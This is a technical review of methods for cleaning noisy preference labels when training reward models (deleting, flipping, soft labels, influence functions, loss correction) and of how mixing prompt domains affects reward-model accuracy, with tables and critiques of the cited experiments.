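Direct overlap between the training data and the benchmarks looks less likely than one might think from the models' tendency to match wrong benchmark labels. The team removed training examples that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt. A later search for sequences as short as five words, in both prompts and answers, found no further real overlap. Paraphrased benchmark items could still have slipped through.

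### Deleting or flipping the rejected pairs

The Skywork model trained on the 26 million kept pairs averages 85.8 on seven benchmarks. An experimental version also trained on rejected pairs, with the winner and loser swapped, averages 88.6 and scores higher on all seven.

A human check of the filter goes a long way towards explaining this. Liu and colleagues drew random samples of kept and flipped pairs and asked people whether they agreed with the resulting labels. They repeated the check with their 2024 reward models as the filter:

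| Reward model used as the filter | Agreement with kept labels | Agreement with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| 2024 model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

With both new models as the filter, the flipped labels were cleaner than the kept ones, so adding them gave the reward model many more comparisons at a lower error rate. With the smaller 2024 model as the filter, 43% of the flipped labels would have been wrong. The ablation shows the same pattern. After eight rounds, flipping added 4 points when human labels guided the filter and 0.3 points when they did not. Without human labels, flipping lowered the score at most earlier checkpoints.

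In the ablation, the filtered and flipped set uses only pairs from the original set, yet it scores 10.8 points higher than the original labels. The extra data therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

The flipped pairs may also be more useful for training than most. Language models labelled much of the public data, and a polished style can sway them. When a judge wrongly preferred the more polished answer, flipping the pair gives the reward model an example in which the better answer is preferred despite its plainer style. Results on RM-Bench are consistent with this guess. The flipped pairs cut errors by a fifth on its easy version and by about half on its hard version, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Liu and colleagues call the benefit of flipping purely empirical. They did not examine the flipped pool further, and they warn that it may contain noisy preferences.

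*Clean First, Align Later* found that deleting usually works better than flipping. Its experiments trained Llama 3 8B on original and cleaned versions of four datasets, first to imitate the winning answers and then with DPO. A separate reward model scored the answers that the resulting policies wrote. These are the average scores for two kinds of second opinion:

| Second opinion and treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
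|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Deleting pairs beat flipping their labels in all eight comparisons. This does not contradict the Skywork result if the benefit of flipping depends on the judge's accuracy. The judges here were off-the-shelf models without human labels from the project to guide them, and a judge that is only slightly more accurate than the original labels turns many correct labels into wrong ones. Flipping had another drawback in this set-up, because the policy first learned to imitate whichever answer was labelled the winner.

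GPT-4o also compared the policies' answers. When GPT-4o had filtered the data, the cleaned policy won or tied in 67.5% of comparisons on UltraFeedback and 73% on PKU-SafeRLHF, but only 49% on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2. Ties count in the cleaned policy's favour, so equal policies would score above 50%. On HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, the uncleaned policy therefore won more than half the comparisons, even though the judge had also filtered the cleaned policy's training data.

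Deleting the pairs that most of the six reward models rejected did better, with win-or-tie rates between 65% and 77%. That filter did not use GPT-4o, so this is some of the better evidence that filtering pairs can improve answers. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting only the pairs that all six rejected, a subset of those the majority rejected, cut the average score from 6.32 to 3.27, while deleting the larger set raised it to 8.48. Label quality can hardly explain both changes. Large differences between training runs might, in which case some of the gains in the table could also be luck.

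In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Skywork team, cleaned HH-RLHF and relabelled far more pairs than they deleted. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair four times. They kept a pair if at least three verdicts agreed, and removed pairs with a two–two split, identical or empty answers, or a winner that GPT-4 judged harmful.

The filtering removed only 4.7% of the 76,256 training pairs, but GPT-4 disagreed with the original label on 29% of the remaining pairs, and its choice apparently became the new label. Song and colleagues estimate that 14.9% of the labels in the same training set are wrong. If that is about right, nearly half of GPT-4's changes replaced a correct label, even if it caught every wrong one. The filtering also removed 39% of the pairs in the harmlessness test set as harmful, which leaves fewer cases where a reward model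 has to find the less harmful of two bad answers.

The team then trained two small policies with DPO on the original and the cleaned data. Starling-34B, an open reward model, scored the answers of the policies trained on cleaned data 0.3 to 0.8 points higher on each test. Starling-34B was itself trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers, so GPT-4 influenced both the cleaning and the scores. Neither people nor an independent judge compared these answers.

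### Checks on the policies' answers

People did judge answers in another experiment by Liu, Yi and colleagues. They trained the same policy, Alpaca-7B, with PPO and four existing reward models of about 7 billion parameters. Three postgraduates then compared the policy's answers with the winning answers in the dataset:

| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned test set | Policy's answer won | Policy's answer lost |
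|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80% | 2% |

More accurate reward models produced better answers, and GPT-4 ranked the four policies in the same order. Average reward during training, which was highest with Beaver-7B and lowest with Starling-7B, was a misleading guide to answer quality. The four reward models came from different developers with different training data, and none was trained on the cleaned dataset. The experiment therefore supports choosing an accurate reward model, but the human comparisons did not test whether cleaning HH-RLHF produces one.

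The Skywork team ran reinforcement learning with its 2024 and 2025 reward models, both with 8 billion parameters, and averaged the results over four chat benchmarks, which normally use language models to grade answers. A version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.2 before reinforcement learning, 31.6 after training with the 2024 reward model, and 40.9 after training with the 2025 model. Qwen2.5-7B started at 40.0 and reached 45.9 with the 2024 model and 52.3 with the 2025 model. These differences are large, but the 2025 reward model was trained on hundreds of times as many pairs as the 2024 model. The team did not train a policy with a reward model trained on the uncurated pool, so the results don't show how filtering affected the answers.

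Liu and colleagues also tested best-of-N on problems with known solutions, where a grader's taste plays no role. Their reward models selected correct answers more often as N grew, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This shows that the reward models select well, but again there was no comparison to uncurated data. Their human evaluation covered the reward models' rankings, not a policy's answers. On a private set of pairs, the best 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

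Hu and colleagues also used best-of-N. Their policy generated up to 50 answers to each prompt in AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, and the reward models from before and after the human review each picked one. They report the win rates only as a plot and don't name the judge. If they used GPT-4, as AlignBench normally does, the judge was the same model that had filtered the pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that their reward models choose better answers than the policy gives unaided, but the plot only compares the two reward models with each other.

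Anugraha and colleagues used their R3 reward models to label pairs for DPO, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on them, and had GPT-4.1 mini grade its answers. The policy's score on WildBench, a set of real user requests, rose from 15.7 to 23.5 with a 14-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 4,000 hard examples, and to 21.7 with an 8-billion-parameter one trained on 14,000 examples. GPT-4.1 mini was not an independent judge, because it had also written some of the rubrics and wrong answers in R3's training data and shortened the longest reasoning texts. The two reward models differ in size as well as data, so we can't tell from these scores whether removing the easy examples helped.

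Melikidze and colleagues tried using a Skywork-Reward-V2 model to produce the labels in their pipeline. It scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the LLM judge they had been using, but the policies trained on its labels were significantly worse.

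## Filtering by reward gap or influence, and correcting noise without deleting data

Annotators and LLM judges have to read every pair they check. It takes less work to train a reward model on the noisy data and find which labels it fits poorly, or which examples make it worse at predicting other labels. This filtering needs no outside judgment, but it estimates noise from the same labels that may be wrong.

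### Preference strength

Preference strength is the gap between the scores of the labelled winner and loser, averaged over several reward models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and computed, for each pair i,

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x_i, y_i^+) - r_m(x_i, y_i^-)\big].$$

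A negative preference strength means that the models, on average, score the labelled loser higher than the labelled winner. One HH-RLHF pair, in which a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, has a preference strength of −5.86. The labelled winner is "That's a tough one." and the loser is a paragraph of sensible advice.

About 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs had a negative strength, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. To check whether low values indicate errors, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs and sorted them by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the original labels in the strongest group, 54% in the group nearest zero and 16% in the weakest. They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. On the validation set, models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance, and models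 trained on the next two were right about 50% of the time. The strongest tenth was useful but not the best, because the model quickly overfitted to its easy pairs.

Wang and colleagues therefore sort the data into incorrect, ambiguous and strong preferences. They delete none of it, and test three changes to the training instead:

- Flipping applies only to the weakest pairs, for example the bottom 10%.
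- An adaptive margin subtracts μ̂ from the new model's score gap before computing the loss. The model then has to separate the answers widely when the preference is strong.
- Soft labels replace the certain label 1 with the probability σ(μ̂). A strength of 3 gives a label of 0.95, a strength of 0 gives 0.5, and a strength of −2 gives 0.12, which favours the labelled loser.

With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the new model's score gap equals the average gap of the ten earlier models, so the new model inherits any mistake that the ten share. They are likely to share many, since they differ only in the order of their training data.

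Accuracy on a noisy validation set can be misleading. Standard training reached a higher peak than flipping or soft labels on the original labels, but not on GPT-4's labels or on the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the higher peak to the model fitting noise in the original labels. Standard training also lost accuracy on all three sets after about 4,500 steps, while flipping and soft labels stayed stable. The differences are small, with all the methods scoring between roughly 66% and 71% on the original labels.

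Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B with PPO, using each reward model. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting policies with one trained using the standard reward model, on 100 prompts per test. The table gives wins and losses; the rest were ties.

| Treatment | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
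| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Flipping and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

This is good evidence by the standards of the field. The noise is natural, and the judge had no part in computing preference strength. GPT-4 also agreed with human annotators on 91% of comparisons, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (93%). The gain on harmful prompts is far too large to be chance, but the 24 to 16 result on helpfulness could be. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, flipping and soft labels both scored about 55, against 50 for the standard policy. Their answers were also 8% and 14% longer, respectively, which may have raised their scores with an LLM judge. None of the policy tests included a reward model trained with the weakest pairs deleted, so they can't show whether flipping or softening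 a label is better than removing it.

### Preference Difference

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, do delete pairs. They train one initial reward model R on all the data and compute each pair's Preference Difference,

$$\mathrm{PD}_i = \big|R(x_i, y_i^+) - R(x_i, y_i^-)\big|,$$

and then keep the pairs with the highest values. Because the formula uses the absolute gap, a pair that the model ranks firmly against its label gets a high value and stays in the data. The pair about studying for a test would survive this filter, although it is near the bottom by preference strength. Preference Difference is a filter for close pairs, and it catches wrong labels only where they happen to fall on close pairs.

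The argument for removing close pairs is that a single label overstates how clear the preference is. If a share p of people would prefer the winner, the gradient from one label differs from the gradient averaged over many people's labels by 1 − p. That error is 0.5 for an even split and 0.05 when 95% agree. Lin and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the expected error in the loss, but their derivation multiplies two averages as if they were independent, although both depend on the score gap. Without that step, the error in the loss is zero for a tie and largest at a gap of about 1.3, so the gradient argument is the better one.

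They tested the filter on HH-RLHF, keeping between 40% and 90% of the pairs and holding the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness data fixed. They also trained on random subsets of the same sizes, a control that many filtering experiments lack. Pairwise accuracy on the test set stayed about the same whichever subset they used. Their "calibrated accuracy" rose as they filtered more, but fell with the random subsets.

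Calibrated accuracy is the average probability that the reward model gives to the labelled winner. Like the reward margin, it can rise when the scores move further apart, even if the ranking doesn't change. A model trained on clear pairs will produce wider gaps, so higher calibrated accuracy is weak evidence that the filter made the model better at ranking responses.

The policies did improve. GPT-4 compared their answers with the winning answers in the test set, and these are the best win rates for each kind of training data, with the share of pairs kept:

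| Policy and method | All pairs | Random subset | Filtered by Preference Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% (70% kept) | 69.9% (40% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% (40% kept) | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% (60% kept) | 75.0% (50% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90% kept) | 73.6% (60% kept) |

Each figure is the best of several subset sizes, which inflates the scores of both the filter and the random control. With 512 test prompts, the standard error is about two points. The filtered data still beat the best random subset by at least six points every time, an advantage that did not appear in pairwise accuracy.

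The scale of the scores may be one reason. PPO usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the team did not rescale the rewards, wider score gaps would have weakened the penalty relative to the reward and let the policy move further. Multiplying the original model's scores by a constant would test this explanation. The explanation can't account for the DPO result, since DPO uses no separate reward model.

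### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much a single training example raises or lowers the loss on validation examples, without retraining the model each time. For a training pair zᵢ and a validation pair zⱼ it is

$$I(z_i, z_j) = -\nabla L(z_j)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i),$$

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The gradient of the training pair gives the direction in which that pair pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian turns the push into an actual movement, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. The gradient of the validation pair then shows whether this movement helps or hurts. Removing zᵢ should change the validation loss in proportion to −I, so a positive influence marks a pair that the model might be better off without.

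Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, applied this to a reward model with a billion parameters. The Hessian for all the weights would be too large to invert, so they calculated influence with an iterative solver, using only the roughly 1.2 million weights that LoRA adds. Their data was about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. They averaged each training pair's influence over 100 validation pairs, dropped the training pairs with the highest averages and retrained from the original checkpoint.

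When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used influence functions to choose which pairs to remove, removing 10% raised test accuracy by 1.5 points over training on all the pairs. This was the largest gain among the shares they tried, but with 1,000 test pairs it isn't statistically significant. At that share, influence functions beat random removal and gradient similarity, a simpler method that leaves out the Hessian. Gradient similarity was better at finding the most useful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked highest cut accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked highest cut it to 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias did not train a policy.

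The set-up can also make a good label look harmful. To save computation, the reward model took the two summaries as input but not the post they summarised. An annotator who rejected a fluent summary because it misreported the post would have been right, but the model could not learn that without the post. The validation labels came from the same crowd of annotators, so a bias that most of them shared would also make correct labels that went against it look harmful.

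### Correcting the loss

Loss correction requires only an estimate of how often labels of each kind are wrong, so there is no need to decide which particular labels to delete or flip. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) applies it to single answers labelled good or bad, such as those that users have liked or disliked, and leaves preference pairs to future work.

CleanRM gives each answer x two flip rates: μ(x), the probability that a good answer receives a bad label, and ν(x), the probability that a bad answer receives a good one. Write L₁ for the ordinary loss if the answer is good and L₀ for the loss if it is bad. The corrected losses for a good label and a bad label are

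$$\tilde L(\text{good}) = \frac{(1-\nu)L_1 - \mu L_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde L(\text{bad}) = \frac{(1-\mu)L_0 - \nu L_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

Suppose μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1. A good label then has the loss (0.9L₁ − 0.2L₀)/0.7, and a bad label has the loss (0.8L₀ − 0.1L₁)/0.7. An answer that really is good receives a good label 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so its expected loss is

$$\frac{0.8\,(0.9L_1 - 0.2L_0) + 0.2\,(0.8L_0 - 0.1L_1)}{0.7} = \frac{0.70\,L_1}{0.7} = L_1.$$

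The L₀ terms cancel, leaving the loss that a clean label would have given. The same calculation for a bad answer, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, gives L₀. Over many examples, the reward model therefore trains towards the same target as it would on clean data, even though nobody has identified the wrong labels.

The correction increases variance. If the reward model gives an answer an 80% chance of being good, L₁ is 0.22 and L₀ is 1.61. The corrected loss is −0.17 for a good label and 1.81 for a bad one. For a good answer, these average to 0.22, but they are further apart than the original losses. The formula gives the largest weights to the labels closest to random. When both flip rates are 0.45, it divides by 0.1, so the loss for a single good label becomes 5.5L₁ − 4.5L₀.

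With the usual cross-entropy loss, the correction in effect replaces the labels 1 and 0 in the example above with 1.29 and −0.14. Soft labelling instead moves them towards the middle. Noise makes good and bad answers look more alike on average than they are, and the correction undoes this by exaggerating the difference between their labels.

### Where the flip rates come from

Noisy labels alone can't determine the flip rates. If 70% of answers of a certain kind are labeled good, the labels could all be correct, or all the answers could be good and 30% of the labels wrong. CleanRM resolves this with a small set of trusted labels, 5% of the training data in the experiments.

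A small network takes the language model's internal representation of an answer and outputs the two rates. CleanRM uses them to convert each noisy label r into an estimated true label, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). It then compares the converted labels with the trusted ones by optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between two items grows with the distance between their representations and the difference between their labels, so the best plan mostly matches similar answers. Training then adjusts the network's rates to reduce the total mismatch. If polite refusals are nearly always good in the trusted set but have bad labels 30% of the time in the noisy set, raising μ for refusals to about 0.3 makes their converted labels close to the trusted ones on average.

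The proof that the corrected loss is unbiased assumes the true rates are known, but a rough estimate can still help. If μ is really 0.2 and the network estimates 0.1, with ν correct, the expected loss for a good answer is 0.875L₁ + 0.125L₀, compared with 0.8L₁ + 0.2L₀ without correction. The proof that the network can find the true rates makes the stronger assumption that trusted labels of both kinds exist near every answer. A trusted set of 5% is unlikely to include both kinds near answers to unusual prompts.

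SelectiveRM, the optimal-transport method that Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, needs no trusted labels. It matches the noisy labels with the reward model's own predictions for similar answers and leaves out the data that are hardest to match. If the estimated noise rate is 20%, the hardest 20% are left out and have no effect on that update. This deletion isn't final, because SelectiveRM chooses again at every step as the predictions change.

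Leaving labels out produced only part of the method's gains. On HelpSteer, standard training explained 9% of the variance, matching all the data explained 26%, and matching only part of it explained 31%, so most of the gain came from the matching itself. On UltraFeedback, the same three figures were 40%, 41% and 46%, so most of the gain came from leaving labels out.

### Results with artificial noise

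The CleanRM experiments compare correction with filtering on three datasets whose training labels the team had corrupted. The test labels were left clean. This is the share of their variance that each reward model explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching (keeps low-loss examples) | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
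| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef (also uses trusted labels) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Co-teaching and SelectiveRM had no access to the trusted labels, so TrainRef is the fairer comparison, and CleanRM's lead over it is modest. The ranking also depends on the metric, since SelectiveRM had a lower mean absolute error than CleanRM on HelpSteer (0.119 against 0.163) and UltraFeedback (0.161 against 0.204).

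The type of noise used in the experiments probably helped CleanRM. Each answer's chance of a flipped label was based on another reward model's predictions, so the flip rate was a fairly smooth function of the answer. A network that estimates flip rates from the answer should be able to learn such a pattern. Labeling mistakes caused by fatigue or a confusing guideline may not follow one.

For the policy test, Pan and colleagues trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF and used them to train two policies with GRPO. The language model DeepSeek-V4 Flash then judged the policies' responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful content. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, the share of safe responses on the benchmark HarmBench was 67% with the untreated reward model, 73% with SelectiveRM and 79% with CleanRM. On the toxicity prompts of the benchmark FFT, the shares were 29%, 43% and 52%. With Llama 3.1 8B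 as the policy, the three reward models ranked in the same order on every test.

The judge was not used in training, and the gains are large. But the judge counts any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%, and the team did not measure helpfulness. The results support using correction for artificial noise in safety labels. It is still untested whether correction also beats filtering on annotators' real errors.

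Another option is to leave the data unchanged and make the reward model less prone to fitting noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors. With 40% of training labels flipped, this reward model was up to 16.7% more accurate than a standard one. In a separate PPO test without added noise, two human experts preferred the trained policy's answers in 51% of comparisons and the starting policy's in 31%. That comparison shows that the training helped, but not whether a standard reward model would have helped as much.

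### Hard examples and minority preferences

The main objection to all these methods is that they treat disagreement with the rest of the data as a sign of noise, but correct labels can disagree too. Suppose most training pairs favour the longer, more polished solution to a mathematics problem. A pair that correctly favours a plain solution over a polished one with a sign error will then have a low preference strength, conflict with similar examples and perhaps raise the validation loss. These methods would not detect a consistent bias towards polish. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM relies on clean labels being more consistent with similar examples than noisy ones are.

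One reply is that most of the suspicious labels are wrong. GPT-4's judgments matched only 16% of the labels in the weakest HH-RLHF group, which supports this but also implies that flipping the whole group would make about one in six of its labels wrong. GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, in which case the true share is higher.

CleanRM responds that filters can discard examples that are hard but correct, whereas correction keeps every example. This is a fair point about hard examples, as long as the trusted set includes enough of them to estimate their flip rates. But correction doesn't help with minority preferences. CleanRM's own example of noise is a choice between an answer that offers practical help and one that offers empathy. Both are appropriate, but the paper treats practical help as the true preference and counts annotators who prefer empathy as a source of noise.

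Suppose 70% of people prefer practical help and 30% prefer empathy. A standard reward model trained on many such pairs would learn a probability of 70% for the practical answer. Deleting or flipping the minority's labels would push this towards 100%. A correction like CleanRM's, applied to pairs, would do the same if the people who label the trusted set all prefer practical help, because it would treat the 30% as the rate of flipped labels. If the ten reward models have learned the 70/30 split, soft labels preserve it, because the practical answer gets a label of 0.7 whichever answer the annotator chose.

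Preference Difference would tend to drop such pairs. A 70–30 split corresponds to a score gap of 0.85, below the average of between 1.1 and 1.3 in the HH-RLHF experiments. Win rates generally fell when Lin and colleagues kept less than 50% to 60% of the data, although the smallest policy did best at 40%. They suspect that the remaining pairs were so consistent with each other that the reward model learned an oversimplified preference.

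The choice of method should therefore depend on what people disagree about. In CleanRM's other example, a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and one of the answers moves it to 2 PM. A label that favours the 2 PM answer is wrong, so correcting, flipping or deleting it loses nothing of value. For the choice between practical help and empathy, a soft label is safer, because a trusted set would only replace the annotators' mix of preferences with the preferences of whoever labelled that set.

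## Training reward models on mixed prompt sets

A reward model for a general assistant has to score jokes, proofs, refusals and Python functions, so developers usually pool preference pairs from many kinds of prompt. Pooling changes what the model learns. It also changes the averages that developers report, even for the same model.

### One pooled model or several separate ones

Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, tested whether tasks interfere with each other. The data was almost entirely Chinese and covered roleplay, chitchat and text creation. Quan trained reward models based on Qwen-1.8B-Chat, a small language model, on different combinations of the three tasks and tested each model on all of them. These are some of the pairwise accuracies:

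| Training data | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay only | 56.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Chitchat only | 52.4% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Text creation only | 50.8% | 51.0% | 58.1% |
| All three | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |

The pooled model scored 2.8 to 4.7 points worse on each task than the model trained for that task alone. Its training set contained all three single-task training sets, so a lack of data can't explain the lower scores.

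Label noise is not a good explanation for the losses either. Pairs of Quan's annotators agreed only 74% of the time before discussing their differences, but random errors in test labels shrink the measured gap between two models, so the true losses would be larger. Chance is harder to rule out, because all the scores are close to the 50% that guessing would give and the table has no error margins. If each task had 500 test pairs, for example, each score would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

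Quan uses a router to send each prompt to a reward model for its task. Each of these models also has several small add-on modules that judge single aspects of an answer, such as empathy, and a small network that combines them. On roleplay, test accuracy levelled off at 56% after ordinary training on that task and peaked at 68% with the modules. This 12-point gain is more than twice the 4.7 points that roleplay lost when tasks were pooled, so mixing tasks was probably not the main limit on these reward models' accuracy.

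### Combining the Tulu and Skywork data

Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Tulu preference data (270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o), on the 2024 Skywork data (80,000 pairs), and on both combined. They tried all three options on five base models. For each of the five, the combined data gave the highest average score on RewardBench 2, beating the better single dataset by 1.5 to 8.8 points.

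The scores by domain, shown here for reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, are less one-sided. "Focus" tests whether the model recognises an answer that addresses the prompt, and "ties" uses prompts with several equally correct answers.

| Training data | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 75.4 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
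| Skywork | 62.5 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Both | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |

The combined model scores lower than the better single-source model in five of the six domains, including mathematics, where it scores lower than both. It still has the highest average because it avoids the low focus score that comes from training on Tulu data alone and the low factuality score that comes from training on Skywork data alone.

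Part of the conflict with *DMoERM* comes from the choice of baseline. Quan compared the pooled model with the best specialist for each task, while Malik and colleagues compared theirs with single-source models across all tasks. By the second standard, Quan's pooled model looks ordinary, averaging 52.8% over the three tests, compared with 52.3% to 53.3% for the single-task models.

By the first standard, Malik and colleagues' combined models mostly show little gain or loss. Using the better single source for each domain would give Llama 3.1 8B Instruct an average of 73.8, one point above the combined model. For three of the other base models, the difference is less than a point in either direction. The exception is Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, where the combined model is about 6 points ahead, mainly because it scores 87.6 on ties instead of 62.4.

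The combination also had more data than either source, and Malik and colleagues found that training on subsets of the two datasets lowered performance, so some of the gain probably comes from the larger amount of data. Each row also shows the best of several runs with different settings and random seeds. The mathematics domain has only 183 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the drop in mathematics could be due to chance.

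### When tasks help or hurt each other

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, describe how interference arises during training. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on domain d, λ_d the weight of that domain in the mix, and η the learning rate. One training step changes the loss on domain e by approximately

$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta\Big[\lambda_e \lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{d\neq e}\lambda_d\,\langle g_e, g_d\rangle\Big].$$

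The first term is the progress from the domain's own data. The second is the effect of the other domains, which is positive when their gradients point in a similar direction and negative when they conflict. Suppose two domains have equal weight, gradients of length 1, and a cosine of −0.4 between them. The bracket is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the domain still improves, but more slowly. If the other domain's gradient is three times as long, the bracket is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the domain gets worse.

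Su and colleagues tested this with generative reward models, which write a critique and then a verdict. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward for verdicts that matched the label, and added one domain at a time. These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
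| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on code by almost 5 points and lowered it on safety by 3. This makes sense because checking a proof takes similar skills to checking a program, but different skills from judging whether to refuse a request. Adding safety data to mathematics and code data lowered the average score on four mathematics tests by 2.96 points.

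To reduce the interference, Su and colleagues first trained a specialist reward model for each domain. A single student model then wrote its own critiques, and the specialist for that domain scored every token. Training made a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise. With this method, called on-policy distillation, adding safety data lowered the mathematics score by only 0.97 points.

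On RM-Bench, the distilled student averaged 81.3%, the same as the three specialists, compared with 78.7% for ordinary mixed training. But in one test of creative writing, a domain outside the training data, the student scored lower than the ordinary mixed model (65.0% versus 67.7%). Distillation also requires three extra training runs for the specialists, so part of its advantage may come from more computation.

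Su and colleagues also found that equal numbers of prompts don't give domains equal influence. Mathematics critiques were longer and made up 63% of the generated tokens, while safety critiques made up 15%. Without a correction for this imbalance, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 points on safety but hardly changed on mathematics. A filter that removes long answers can therefore change the balance between domains even if it keeps the same share of prompts from each.

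Larger reward models seem to lose less accuracy when trained on mixed prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind HH-RLHF, mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in different proportions, keeping the total at 42,000. Reward models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, which is strong evidence that the two standards conflict. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in the loss reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The paper suggests that reward models may learn to recognise the kind of request and apply the matching standard, and that larger models do this better. Adding comparisons of summaries to the mix did not reduce the performance of large models.

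Finding the right proportions may not eliminate interference. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) varied the share of mathematics data when training policies on mathematics and chat. Increasing that share improved performance in mathematics, but the mixed policies still trailed the best single-domain ones.

### The averaging hypothesis

*Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (Krishna and Sahoo, 2024) proposes that pooling data from many sources averages out the reward model's scores and so weakens the training signal. This would happen if the sources disagreed and the model couldn't tell them apart. Suppose annotators prefer the longer answer 80% of the time in one source and the shorter answer 80% of the time in another. A reward model trained only on the first source would learn to score the longer answer 1.39 higher, while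 one trained on equal parts of both would learn a difference of 0. But if the prompts reveal which source they come from, the model can learn both preferences without averaging them.

Krishna and Sahoo's experiment doesn't test this directly. They selected 2,000 of about 75,000 HH-RLHF pairs whose answers resembled the current policy's in style. They trained a reward model on these pairs, used it to train GPT-2 Medium with PPO, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare the results on 1,000 prompts. Depending on the selection rule, the policy won 50% to 56% of comparisons against one whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random pairs. It won only 36% to 40% against one whose reward model was trained on 75,000 random pairs.

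After a second round of selection and training, the win rates rose to 53–59% and 41–55%, but by then the method had used 4,000 pairs, twice as many as the 2,000 random pairs it was compared with. The policy with the larger reward dataset had also trained for 56 hours, compared with 1.5 hours per round. The results suggest that relevant pairs are slightly more useful than random ones. They aren't evidence that pooling sources does harm, because every pair came from the same dataset.

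### Data quality, relevance and the base model

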